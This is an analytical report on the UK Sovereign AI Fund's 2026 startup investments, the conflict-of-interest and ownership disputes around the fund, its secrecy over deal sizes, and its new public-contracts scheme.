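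| Announced | Company | Round | Valuation | £10m as a share of the round | £10m as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn seed | $5.1bn | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 12 May | Isomorphic Labs | $2.1bn Series B | undisclosed | 0.6% | under 0.6% |
| July | CuspAI | $450m Series B | over $1bn | 3% | under 1.4% |
| 30 July | OLIX | nine figures | over $1bn | under 14% | under 1.4% |
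| 20 August | Callosum | $100m seed | undisclosed | under 14% | under 14% |
| 5 November | Potential Sciences | eight figures, seed | undisclosed | over 10% | unknown |
| 11 November | Fractile | over £500m Series C | over £5bn | under 2% | under 0.2% |
| 17 November | Isomorphic Labs | $5bn Series C | undisclosed | 0.3% | under 0.3% |
| 23 November | Agon | $70m Series A | $450m | 19% | 3% |

### Ineffable Intelligence and learning by trial and error

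The second deal Kendall mentioned at the launch was with Ineffable, David Silver's London company. When DSIT announced it on 27 April, Kendall called it the fund's "second direct investment". Muvija M reported for Reuters that the American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, Europe's largest seed round up to then, and that Nvidia and Google also took part.

Most language models first learn to imitate text people have written. Silver wants to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a reward if it works and becomes more likely to do it again. His team at DeepMind used this method to build programs that learned Go by playing millions of games against themselves. In principle, such a system can discover things that no human has written down.

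Go suits the method because a computer can play a game in seconds and always determine the winner. The method is harder to apply to science, where a million hour-long laboratory experiments run one after another would take 114 years. Ineffable will therefore need either subjects in which a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, or simulations good enough to replace real experiments.

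By September, Silver had recruited six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Hires like these move skilled people from a Google subsidiary to an independent British company, but do not necessarily increase the number of AI researchers in Britain.

The British Business Bank disclosed that it had put $20m into Ineffable's round, which would be about 0.4% of the company. DSIT refused to give the fund's figure, calling it "commercially sensitive". The bank's openness did not stop Ineffable from taking its money, which makes the case for secrecy look weaker.

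### Isomorphic Labs, twice

On 12 May the fund announced its third equity investment, in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, founded it in 2021 within Google's parent company, Alphabet. Thrive Capital led the $2.1bn round. Other investors included Alphabet, two of its investment arms (GV and CapitalG), and the state-backed investors MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

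The company builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A protein's shape helps chemists see where a drug might attach, but they also need to know how tightly it will hold. Isomorphic's software estimates this before anyone makes the molecule, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 possible molecules would bind well enough, and a laboratory can test only 100. Chemists who pick at random will usually find none, but if the software ranks half of the good ones in its top 100, they will find five. A molecule that binds well can still be poisonous, or break down before it reaches the right part of the body, and only trials can show whether it has either problem.

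Isomorphic has been slow to reach that stage. Hassabis had said he expected clinical trials by the end of 2025, but later said he had meant pre-clinical work (Pratty, 2026, *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*). In November 2026 the company was still preparing for its first trials in people. It has paying partners, including the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Novartis.

Investors seemed unconcerned by the delay. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5bn in funding, in a round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia. Every existing investor took part, including the fund. Isomorphic would not disclose its valuation. If the fund invested £10m each time, it has spent £20m on well under 1% of the company.

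This was an odd choice for a fund that, as Tech.eu reported at the launch, usually invested in seed and Series A rounds. The Stack pointed out in its headline that the UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund was now investing in the $2.1bn Series B of a "Google-owned AI lab".

Isomorphic meets the UK government's published test of a British presence, although its parent company is Alphabet. In its August announcement about OLIX, the government said the startups it supports have their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of their staff in Britain. A company needs to meet only one of these criteria, and none concerns ownership. Isomorphic has its headquarters in London, so its jobs and expertise count as British.

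### CuspAI's search for new materials

In July the fund joined a $450m round for CuspAI, a Cambridge company that designs materials with AI, founded by the chemist Chad Edwards and the machine learning researcher Max Welling. The round was worth about two-thirds of the fund's original budget. Sovereign AI (2026) did not name the other new investors or give a valuation. It did credit Edwards with building two "unicorns", or companies worth over $1bn, which implies that CuspAI is one. The London venture firm LocalGlobe already held shares in both CuspAI and OLIX, which later became a matter of dispute.

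CuspAI's customers specify the properties they want in a material, and its models generate structures that might have them, whereas chemists usually start with a material and measure its properties. One target is a filter that removes PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, from drinking water. The material would have to capture the PFAS, let the water through, survive months of use and be cheap to make. If each requirement independently ruled out nine in ten candidates, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

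A model that proposes better candidate materials could save years of work, but a structure that looks excellent on a computer may prove unstable in the laboratory or impossible to produce by the tonne. Sovereign AI published no figures on how many of CuspAI's designs had been made successfully, either in the laboratory or at scale. The listed uses range from batteries to carbon capture, so the company could matter a great deal to British industry. It could reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI only indirectly, for example by finding a better material for chips.

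### Why memory limits speed

OLIX, which became the fund's fifth equity investment at the end of July, is trying to reduce that dependence more directly. Like Fractile, which the fund backed in November, it designs chips for inference. A chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data, a problem that both companies want to solve and that also matters to Callosum. The chip in the earlier example generated only 50 tokens a second for one user because it had to fetch all 70 billion bytes of the model for each token.

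The delay comes from moving data between memory and the processor. A processor's built-in memory is very fast but far too small to hold a large model, so manufacturers keep the model on separate memory chips beside the processor. These chips hold much more for the same price, but their data has to reach the processor through a limited number of connections. Moving a number across those connections can also take more energy than the calculation itself.

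A chip can share each fetch of the model among many users, but this helps less when users work with long documents. The model stores data on every token so that it does not have to process the token again, and users cannot share this data. If the data takes up 300,000 bytes per token, a 100,000-token document adds 30 billion bytes to every fetch and cuts the chip's speed from 50 tokens a second to 35. With two such users, each gets 27 tokens a second, so the chip's total output rises by about half instead of doubling. A few more users would fill its memory.

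One solution is to keep the whole model in the built-in memory of many chips. If each chip has room for 250 million bytes, the model needs 280 of them. Suppose each chip reads its part at 50 trillion bytes a second and then passes its result to the next. Reading all 280 parts takes 1.4 thousandths of a second, so the system can write about 700 tokens a second for one user, ignoring the time spent passing results along. That is 14 times as fast as the original chip. But the customer has to buy 280 chips, and would need another 120 to hold the notes on a single 100,000-token document.

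### How OLIX and Fractile respond

OLIX plans a family of chips, each of which handles one part of an AI model's work. The UK government did not specify the parts. A natural division would be between reading the question and writing the answer, because the two tasks suit different chips.

Using separate chips to read requests and write answers works well only if the two types are in balance. Suppose a customer buys just enough of each, and users then start asking for answers twice as long. The writing chips can then handle only half as many requests, so the reading chips sit idle half the time. A data centre full of ordinary GPUs could switch some of them from reading to writing. OLIX also has to compete with the mixed-chip systems that Nvidia and Amazon announced in March.

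Fractile set out in 2024 to do calculations inside the memory, so that the model's parameters barely have to move. But the calculating circuits take up space that could have stored more of the model. In November the Cabinet Office described Fractile's approach only in general terms, as rethinking chips, software and machine learning together. Designing them together suits such a chip because the software has to decide where each part of a model goes. A method that shrinks the model or the working data it stores would also reduce the number of chips a customer needs.

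The government published no speeds, prices or delivery dates for either company's chips when it announced the investments. Both companies also face the risk that AI will change faster than they can design hardware, because a chip takes years to develop and a new kind of model might need a different balance of memory and calculation. The fund has also invested in people trying to invent such models, including Silver. But reinforcement learning involves running a model repeatedly to generate attempts, so Ineffable could become a good customer for fast inference chips.

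### The AI Hardware Plan

The two chip investments followed the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which Kendall's department had published on 8 June. The plan argues that the market is moving from general-purpose GPUs to chips for particular jobs, especially inference, and that this gives new companies an opening. It names Fractile and OLIX among Britain's leading hardware firms and says the Sovereign AI Fund "is prioritising compute".

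The plan promises over £1.1bn of support. The main items are:

- £750m for a supercomputer that combines many types of chip, including £400m to buy specialised ones;
- up to £150m from the British Business Bank for a hardware venture fund that the American firm Playground Global will run;
- £120m for research and prototypes, including at least £20m more for the laboratory where ARIA is testing Callosum's system;
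- £80m for training chip designers and other specialists;
- £18m for research on hardware security.

These add up to £1.118bn, so the total seems to exclude the Sovereign AI Fund. About two-thirds of the total is for one supercomputer.

The £400m includes the advance market commitment for inference chips, which the government raised from £100m to £150m and planned to award that summer. The government would then spend another £250m on specialised hardware. For OLIX or Fractile, an order from this budget could matter much more than an investment from the fund. A £150m order would be worth 15 times the fund's usual maximum investment, and the company would not have to give up any shares. It would also show other customers that the chips work.

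Under the plan, the state owns shares in chip companies, pays for the laboratory that tests their products and will choose which chips to buy. The fund is supposed to help build a "pipeline" of companies whose technology could go into the public supercomputers. If the state buys from OLIX, its shares in OLIX should rise in value. A rival such as Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with light, could reasonably worry about fair treatment. Publishing the laboratory's test results would help to show that the state had chosen the best chip.

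Staffing is a constraint as well as money. The plan forecasts a shortage of 10,400 semiconductor workers by 2030, most acute in chip design. OLIX and Fractile both have offices in London and Bristol, so they probably compete for some of the same engineers. If the fund helps both to expand faster than universities can train people, part of its money may simply go on higher salaries.

Success would still leave Britain dependent on foreign factories, because the plan accepts that the most advanced chips are made in a few places abroad. Narayan said in the OLIX announcement that countries that build chips "will build leverage". A British design that others could not easily replace would provide some leverage, but it would not protect Britain if the factory's government stopped exports.

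### Potential Sciences calculates its own data

On 5 November the fund backed a much smaller company, Potential Sciences, in a seed round of at least eight figures. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) lists the other investors as including several small venture firms and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The fund also gave the startup time on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI.

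AI models for drug discovery usually learn from laboratory measurements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Potential Sciences calculates data from the laws of physics instead. Quantum chemistry can predict how a molecule's electrons are arranged, and therefore how the molecule will behave, but accurate calculations take a lot of computing. The company rewrote the software for GPUs, which its founder, Hatem Helal, says makes the code 100 times more efficient, with "gold-standard accuracy".

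With the method that chemists usually call the gold standard, doubling a molecule's size makes the calculation take about 128 times as long, so a hundredfold saving would let a chemist study molecules not quite twice as large. The same budget could instead produce 100 times as many examples of small molecules for training AI. The company then has to show that a model trained on these examples can make accurate predictions about the larger molecules that matter in medicine.

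This deal fits the fund's original purpose better than its investments in Isomorphic. A £5m contribution could have been a large part of the round, and free GPU time cuts the startup's main cost of producing data. The investment probably changed what the company could do, even if other investors would eventually have supplied the money.

### How much of Fractile does the state own?

Six days later the government announced that the fund and the British Business Bank had invested in Fractile. The round was worth over £500m and valued the company at over £5bn. The American venture investors CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint also took part. Fractile had previously raised £165m in May.

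At a valuation of £5bn, £10m buys 0.2% of Fractile. For that stake to repay the fund's original £500m, Fractile would have to be worth £250bn, even if it never issued another share. For the fund to make 7.2 times its money, as in the earlier example of a £5m investment, Fractile would have to reach £36bn. Fractile was not among the fund's five equity investments by August, so the fund appears to have missed the May round and probably paid a much higher price per share in November.

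The Telegraph gave a very different account in the story that Telecompaper repeated, reporting that the fund put in "hundreds of millions of pounds". A contribution of £200m would have bought about 4% of the company and made up as much as 40% of the round. This is hard to reconcile with the fund's other activity. It would have used over 90% of the roughly £218m that, by the earlier estimate, the fund had for buying shares. The Budget had just given the fund more money, but it also invested in Isomorphic six days after the Fractile announcement and in Agon six days after that.

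In early December Sovereign AI still advertised its usual investment range of £1m to £10m on its website. A £200m investment would also have been much larger than the deals the fund's committee normally approves, and would probably have needed the Treasury's consent. The Telegraph may also have counted money from the British Business Bank.

The government has not published how much it invested in Fractile, so outsiders cannot tell whether taxpayers own 0.2% of the company or 4%. The usual range is not a strict cap, so the investment could be unusually large.

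### Agon and the virtual battlefield

The fund's investment in Agon, announced on 23 November, was its first alongside the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, and Junaid Hussain, a co-founder of the defence company Cambridge Aerospace, started Agon. The venture firms Northzone, Lakestar, XYZ and Lux Capital also joined the $70m round, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). Wraight notes in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026) that the two state funds did not disclose their share.

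Agon builds simulations for training and testing military AI, such as systems that defend against drones or have to keep working when an enemy jams their communications. Simulation is attractive because proving a system reliable takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an army would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. Staging 300 real drone attacks would be slow and expensive, while a computer could simulate them overnight. But the result applies only to the simulated situations, and a real enemy will look for situations that the simulation left out.

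State investment may be more useful to Agon than to a drug designer, because Agon's customers are mostly governments. They may trust a supplier more if Britain's national security investors have examined it. Constant called the joint investment "a strong endorsement", though a Ministry of Defence contract would be a stronger one.

Agon has a second office in Berlin and aims to serve all of Europe, so it could help Britain and its neighbours rely less on American military software. It was still the fund's most recent equity investment in early December. The next two companies the fund announced, Doubleword and Arondite, had won public contracts and did not sell the fund any shares, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026).

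### Did the companies need the state's money?

Isomorphic described its $5bn round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than it wanted to accept. If the fund put £10m into such a round, it probably bought shares that another investor would have bought. Taxpayers may still profit, but the company ends up with the same amount of cash. Ineffable, CuspAI and Fractile were not obviously short of money either. OLIX had already raised $220m that year when the fund invested.

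Sovereign AI says on its website that "any serious VC can write a cheque". It claims to add things that private investors cannot, including supercomputer time, fast visas, grants and public contracts. In its May strategy, it also argued that early support would attract private capital and give companies roots in Britain. Joséphine Kant, who leads the fund's investments, said the aim was for companies like CuspAI to grow "because of" being in the UK.

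This is a good argument for the other support, but a weaker one for buying shares. In April the fund gave six startups computing time without investing in them. The support is also worth little to the richest companies. A full award of GPU time would cost £1m to £2m to rent, and refunds for ten visas come to at most £140,000. Together they are worth less than 1% of CuspAI's round and less than 0.5% of Fractile's. For a startup raising £10m, they could be worth a fifth of the round. Only public contracts are large enough to make much difference to a company like Fractile.

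The claim that the fund attracts private capital is also hard to apply to these rounds, because Sequoia and Lightspeed did not need the British government to introduce them to David Silver. In May the fund regretted that British companies so often raised money abroad, but American firms led the rounds for Ineffable and Isomorphic, and the fund's usual contribution is too small to change that.

A better defence of joining popular rounds is that venture funds depend on a few big winners, and the companies that look most likely to become one usually attract many investors. A state fund that invested only where nobody else would might end up with the companies that private investors had good reason to reject. Brander, Du and Hellmann's study also supports investing alongside private money.

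However, the fund can also back companies that have some private investors but are raising rounds small enough for public money to matter, as Potential Sciences did. If the fund put £10m into each of the five largest rounds in the table, its £50m made up about 0.7% of the $9.3bn they raised. The same £50m would have bought 10% stakes in ten companies worth £50m each, at £5m per stake.

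## May to December 2026: disputes over conflicts of interest, ownership and disclosure

In May 2026 Suzanne Ashman, who had spent ten years as a venture investor, became the fund's first managing partner. Her former firm LocalGlobe had invested in CuspAI and OLIX in 2024, and the fund bought shares in both in the summer of 2026. Critics have since asked who stands to gain from the fund's investments, how British its companies are, and why the government will not reveal what it paid.

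### A managing partner from LocalGlobe

When Sovereign AI (2026) announced the appointment, it praised Ashman's record of backing founders "from Tessian to Open Cosmos". Tessian, a London email security company, agreed in 2023 to be bought by the American firm Proofpoint. That is a normal success for a venture investor, but a sovereign fund is supposed to make such sales less common.

According to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), Ashman was the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a three-month, five-stage process. The fund's staff, other civil servants and outside experts interviewed the candidates, and the recruiters telephoned former colleagues.

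On 13 May an MP asked what the government had done about possible conflicts of interest, including Ashman's "personal connections". She is married to Euan Blair, a son of the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair, and Labour was in government. Narayan replied that hers was a civil service appointment in which ministers had played no part. He added that the managing partner steps aside from decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict, under arrangements agreed with the department's permanent secretary.

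The fund had put the same assurance on its website by 15 May, a week before Narayan answered. It called the page a declaration of interests but listed no shareholdings. MPs therefore knew that Ashman would step aside when she had a conflict, but not which companies this applied to.

### What the leaked statement added

In October The Nerve, a British news site, made a freedom of information request about Ashman's investments in AI companies. DBIST refused, saying that answering would cost too much, but mistakenly attached her private statement of interests to its refusal email. It later asked The Nerve to delete the documents. Williamson (2026) reported their contents in *Revealed* on 4 December.

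Ashman still holds carried interest, a share of the profits, in 17 investment vehicles set up by LocalGlobe and its sister fund Latitude. Williamson used company filings to link three of the 17 to CuspAI and OLIX. Ashman had also invested her own money directly in a third startup that the Sovereign AI Fund supports. The Sovereign AI Fund owned shares in nine companies by late November. If the third startup is among them, Ashman, the fund's managing partner, has a financial interest in three of the nine.

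The value of such an interest depends on figures that are not public. For example, if a venture fund paid £2m for shares that are now worth £50m, and its managers keep 20% of the profit, they would receive £9.6m. A partner entitled to a tenth of that would get £960,000. If state support then raised the company's value by 10%, the partner would gain another £100,000. The real sum could be zero, because losses on the venture fund's other companies count against the profit.

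The obvious risk is that the state overpays for shares in a company in which an official has a financial interest. That risk was probably small in these two deals, because LocalGlobe and Latitude also bought shares in the summer rounds, and £10m from the fund would have been too little to set the price of CuspAI's $450m round.

Later decisions could matter more. The state has set aside up to £150m to buy inference chips, which OLIX makes, though Ashman may have no say in that purchase. In November the fund backed Fractile, which competes with OLIX. Backing or rejecting a rival can change OLIX's value, so part of the conflict would remain if Ashman stepped aside only when the committee discussed OLIX. The published rule is broad enough to cover Fractile, but the government does not appear to have said whether Ashman took part in the decision to back it.

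A future sale could also create a conflict of interest for Ashman. Carried interest pays out when a venture fund sells its shares, so a high offer for OLIX from an American company might benefit her personally while defeating the fund's purpose. Taxpayers would also profit from the sale, so the conflict would be harder to see in the fund's financial results.

Nothing made public shows that Ashman influenced the investments in CuspAI or OLIX, or broke the rule. The leaked statement cannot establish whether she did either, because it is dated 10 November, months after both deals. She may well have given the department an earlier version in May, when the permanent secretary agreed the arrangements.

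The government's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Anyone who has backed British AI startups for ten years will have kept some interest in them, and carried interest is hard to sell because its value is uncertain. A blind trust would not help, since Ashman already knows which companies the vehicles hold. Barring the fund from investing in any of those companies would punish the companies. Stepping aside is probably the best of these options, but the fund's investment team had only four people in November, so her own staff would assess companies in which they knew she had an interest.

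The fund could answer most of the criticism by publishing a list of the companies concerned, the dates she stepped aside and who chaired the committee in her place. The list would not need to include the value of her interests.

Williamson also pointed out that LocalGlobe had invested in Multiverse, Euan Blair's training company, which has won over £21m in government contracts. This would become a conflict of interest for Ashman if the fund dealt with Multiverse or one of its competitors, but there is no sign that it has.

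### The chair is still a venture investor

James Wise, the fund's chair, has a different problem because he stayed on as a partner at Balderton. He has worked there since 2013 and specialises in AI among other fields, according to Responsible AI UK's *James Wise*. He has sat on or attended the boards of several Balderton companies, including the payments firm GoCardless. He was also involved in selling companies to the American firms Amazon and Epic Games.

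Ashman's conflicts come mainly from past work, whereas Wise can acquire new ones whenever Balderton invests. He could also learn things at the fund that would be useful to Balderton. A startup applying to the fund may reveal its technical results, cash position and the price it hopes to get, and Balderton might be considering the same round or already own shares in a competitor. If Wise had already read the application, stepping aside from the final decision would not stop him from knowing this information.

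No overlap as direct as LocalGlobe's seems to have emerged at Balderton. But Narayan did not explain Wise's role in approving investments, and it is unclear whether the department has published a declaration of his interests.

DSIT did publish a declaration of interests for Matt Clifford, who proposed the fund. According to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), a code of conduct required the department's appointees to declare any private interest, including a close relative's, that might seem to conflict with their public duties. By February 2025 Clifford had given up his shares in the AI company Faculty.

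That declaration was incomplete. The department at first refused to publish all of Clifford's holdings, but Democracy for Sale later obtained the list through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *Revealed*. The list covered nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them held through Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded. The department had also left out his role at an AI investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. The department said that Clifford had declared all his relevant interests to officials.

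The department has handled Clifford and Ashman in much the same way, by collecting the details privately and publishing only some of them. Officials can manage a conflict this way, but outsiders cannot check whether they have. Under the code, board members of public bodies should "declare publicly", which may well apply to Wise. As a civil servant, Ashman probably comes under different rules, even though she chairs the committee that chooses the companies.

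Fuller disclosure is practical. ARIA's *Register of interests* (2025) lists the agency's board members and programme directors by name, and records a "nil return" for those with nothing to declare. The entries include small roles, such as one non-executive director's work advising the trustees of a retirement home.

### Four American-owned companies out of nine?

The dispute over ownership began on 7 July, when the campaign group The New Contract published replies to its freedom of information requests. Tom Darling, a representative of the group, wrote in the New Statesman article *Who owns the future?* (2026) that more than one in three of the companies backed by the fund were American-owned and that the government had attached no conditions to its investments.

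By mid-May the fund had named nine companies: the seven from the launch, plus Ineffable and Isomorphic. "More than one in three" of these means at least four, and other reports of the replies gave the figure as four. Only three of the nine had sold shares to the state. The other six had received supercomputer time, so the figure does not mean that the government had invested in four American-owned businesses.

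Darling did not name the companies. Isomorphic is the clear case, since its parent is Alphabet. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) had nevertheless included it among the first "early-stage British AI companies" to get investment. Ineffable's American investors alone are unlikely to put it on the list, since all the investors in its $1.1bn round together got about 22% of a company worth $5.1bn.

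The others may have American parent companies that their own founders created, which is the reverse of the "flip" that Kendall offered to pay for. The founders register a company, usually in Delaware, make it the owner of the British one and sell new shares in it to American investors. The British company is then entirely American-owned on paper, although the founders still control it and their engineers have not moved.

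Investors have good reasons to ask for a Delaware parent company. American lawyers have standard documents for Delaware companies, and the state's courts have a long record of settling disputes between shareholders. Some American investors also pay less tax on gains from small American companies. An American parent can make it easier for the founders to hire staff in the US or sell the business there later.

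"American-owned" can therefore describe very different companies, and the count does not separate them.

| Ownership | Who controls the company | Who profits from a sale | Is a parent under US law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an American group, like Isomorphic | Mainly the group | Mainly the group | Yes |
| American parent created by British founders | The founders and their investors | The founders and their investors | Yes |
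| British company with some American investors | The founders and their investors | Partly the American investors | No |

All three kinds can pass the fund's test of British presence, which ignores ownership, so a company that passes can still count as American under Darling's test.

### Does an American parent matter?

Having an American parent company does not by itself move any jobs or research, but US authorities can issue orders to that parent. The House of Lords Library cites testimony to the French Senate in June 2025, when Microsoft France's legal director said under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent.

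The risk depends on what a company sells. If it runs AI models for hospitals on its own servers, a US court could order the parent to hand over data that its British subsidiary holds. If it installs software on a customer's isolated network, the parent may have no data to hand over, but a US export order could interrupt the updates the customer would still need. Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of its best models in June showed how quickly such an order can take effect, though Darling notes that the US government later lifted the controls.

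Ministers have not set ownership as the goal. In the ministerial letter *L Leong to B Kidron re AI Debate*, Leong (2025) described the unit's mission as building Britain's ability to "access, influence and, where necessary, control" critical AI. The letter's date seems to be a mistake for January 2026. The US International Trade Administration, which helps American companies to export, quotes the UK government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control". It also points American firms towards the fund's dataset and laboratory grants, which they can join as partners.

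By these definitions, a sovereign AI fund can consistently invest in an American-owned company if the company gives Britain access or influence it would otherwise lack. A small stake in Isomorphic does not obviously do this. Alphabet had already based the company in London, and the fund's shares carry too few votes to influence the company's decisions.

Darling's point about conditions is more damaging than the count. He wrote that the state was "helpless" to prevent the companies from relocating or selling themselves to a large technology firm. That is too strong for sales, because ministers can block some takeovers on national security grounds. It is closer to the truth for relocation, because by promising market terms the fund left itself little room for a contract clause to keep companies in the UK, even though it says it wants them to stay.

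The New Contract favours a larger public stake in technology, so it starts from a different idea of what the fund should do. Darling would put conditions on private access to public data, land and energy, and use government purchasing to support British suppliers. He cites the competition regulator's estimate that restrictive software licences cost British cloud customers at least £500m a year in overcharges, the same amount the fund was originally meant to spend over four years. He also cites a Harvard Business School study in which France's preference for open-source software in public purchasing was associated with a 9% to 18% annual rise in technology startups, though this association does not show how much of the rise the policy caused.

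### What the government keeps secret

The government treats the size and terms of each investment, and the names of some companies it supports, as commercially sensitive. In July, EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reported that the sums in the fund's first three share purchases were undisclosed. The government has not disclosed any since.

There is a case for some secrecy, because founders might prefer private money if taking state investment made their valuations public. Rivals would learn how strong a startup's position is, and the next investor would know what the last one paid. But the valuations of Ineffable, Fractile and Agon are already public, so publishing how much the state put into their rounds would reveal little except how much of each company taxpayers own.

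Other public investors differ in how much they disclose. The British Business Bank disclosed its investment in Ineffable, though DSIT would not disclose the Sovereign AI Fund's. For the Future Fund, the bank publishes the names of companies in which it holds shares and the total amounts lent to those that failed or were sold. In-Q-Tel, which invests for intelligence agencies, has kept even the names of many of its investments secret. The Sovereign AI Fund names most of its companies, so it falls somewhere between the bank and In-Q-Tel.

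The figures may become public anyway under British company law. A company that issues shares must report the number and price to Companies House within a month, and update its list of shareholders at least once a year. For example, if a company issues 1 million shares at £50 each, and its next list shows that BTI, the government company that makes the fund's investments, holds 200,000 of them, then the state paid £10m. If the company has 10 million shares in total, the state owns 2%.

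Anyone could therefore eventually work out many of the stakes, provided BTI holds the shares in its own name. The filings may show whether the fund put £10m or £200m into Fractile. This weakens the argument for keeping the amounts secret for long, but not the argument for keeping the contract terms secret, since companies need not file those in full. Delaware does not publish lists of shareholders, so the UK government's stake could stay hidden if it bought shares in an American parent company registered there.

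The government could publish more while still protecting individual deals. It could publish the total spent on shares every six months, which would show whether it had made a very large investment, and disclose the amount of each investment a year after the deal.

### Who can check

The public can use the Freedom of Information Act to press for more disclosure. A department can withhold information that would harm commercial interests only if the harm outweighs the public interest in releasing it, and applicants can appeal to the Information Commissioner. Refusals on cost are harder to overcome, because central government need not answer a request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. A narrow request for one document therefore has a better chance than a general one about someone's investments.

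MPs can ask written questions, but ministers decide how much to reveal. Narayan's 5 June answer about Ashman's appointment largely repeated the one from 22 May. Select committees can go further by calling witnesses and requesting documents, which they can agree to read in private.

Two Commons committees have already raised similar concerns about Clifford, who took a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA. The Business and Trade Committee asked what assessment the department had made before approving the arrangement, what criteria it used, and whether it would publish the advice. The science and technology committee called the combination "a clear conflict of interest" and asked about safeguards. Either committee could ask the same questions about Ashman and Wise. The most useful witness would be the permanent secretary, who agreed Ashman's arrangements and is personally accountable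 for the fund's value for money.

The National Audit Office has the best access, because it can inspect the fund's contracts and the minutes of its meetings. It could check what the fund paid, what evidence supported the price, and whether Ashman left the room when the committee discussed CuspAI and OLIX. It has already criticised how the government manages conflicts of interest in general. By law, it cannot question the merits of the government's policy aims, but it could examine whether buying shares in Isomorphic served the aims ministers had set for the fund.

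## July to November 2026: a new government, a public-contracts competition and more money

The ministers and departments above the fund changed in the summer of 2026. Rachel Reeves was Chancellor when Kendall launched the fund in April, and DSIT published the AI Hardware Plan on 8 June. By 31 August John Healey was Chancellor, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) was doing at least some of DSIT's work. Since then the fund has gained more money and a new field to invest in, and has started paying startups to build AI for public bodies.

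### Who answers for the fund

Most of the continuity comes from Kanishka Narayan, who answered MPs' questions about the fund in the spring as a junior technology minister and now speaks for it as AI minister.

The department responsible for the fund is harder to identify. In October DBIST handled The Nerve's request for information about Ashman's interests, so it held at least some of the fund's records then. But the Cabinet Office announced the Fractile and Agon investments in November. On 2 December it announced the fund's first contracts jointly with the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, but not DBIST, in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The fund may have moved to the Cabinet Office in the autumn, or the two departments may share it.

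The reorganisation affects who can be held to account. DSIT's permanent secretary had agreed how Ashman would handle conflicts of interest, and was personally accountable to Parliament for the fund's value for money. A committee asking why the fund bought shares in Isomorphic twice might now have to question one official about the May purchase and another about the November one.

### Growth in every postcode

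Kendall had justified the fund mainly by the need to make AI in Britain and to have some leverage over the countries that supply the rest. Healey's ministers kept that argument and added jobs and regional growth. In August the government promised benefits for "people in every postcode". In October Narayan made both arguments, saying that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas" and speaking of rebuilding the country's industrial strength and creating skilled jobs.

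The fund's investments do not yet match this language. When it backed Agon, the government promised "industrial renewal across the country", according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Agon is based in London, with a second office in Berlin. Ineffable and Isomorphic are also in London, CuspAI is in Cambridge, and OLIX and Fractile have offices in London and Bristol. The criteria on the fund's offer page include research in the UK, but not in any particular region.

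Other parts of the Budget do more for the regions. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced money for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. A venture fund is a poor tool for helping the regions because its return depends on finding a big winner. Choosing a weaker company in Leeds over a better one in London would reduce its chance of doing so.

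HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also uses the word "reindustrialise", with cheaper electricity as the means. That could matter more to AI companies than the fund's extra money. In the earlier example, a 100-megawatt data centre paid £131m a year more for power in Britain than in the US, which is nearly as much as the fund's entire increase.

### How the state becomes a customer

The April launch offer included "early procurement opportunities" but gave little detail. That spring the unit asked companies how such a scheme should work, and valued it at £80m in a notice that closed on 16 May (Stotles' *Request for Information*). On 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina, Healey announced the finished version, the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, now worth up to £100m over its lifetime.

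The scheme pays for prototypes that are past early research but have no proven customer. It therefore supports companies at an earlier stage than the government's promise to buy British AI chips, under which a company gets paid only once its hardware passes a test. It is also separate from the £9m grant round for datasets and laboratories, which opened in April.

A public body sets a problem and companies propose ways to solve it. The first four competitions were:

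- for the NHS, AI that automates administrative work, coordinates care or helps staff make decisions;
- for the Ministry of Defence, AI that connects data across military systems and keeps working in the field, including for soldiers on foot who have no network connection;
- for DBIST and ARIA's testing laboratory, hardware or software that gets more work out of the public supercomputers;
- for the National Cyber Security Centre, ways to judge and reduce the risks of a particular AI agent before an organisation lets it loose on its systems.

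The last of these begins to fill the gap that the launch companies left in AI governance and safety. Sovereign AI says on its page that it prefers open-source solutions to that problem. These would help many organisations adopt agents safely, but the winner may have less to sell.

Companies applied after a supplier briefing on 7 September. The fund's team, the departments and independent technical experts judged the bids. The government named the first two winners just over three months after the launch. A second round opens on 7 December, according to Wraight.

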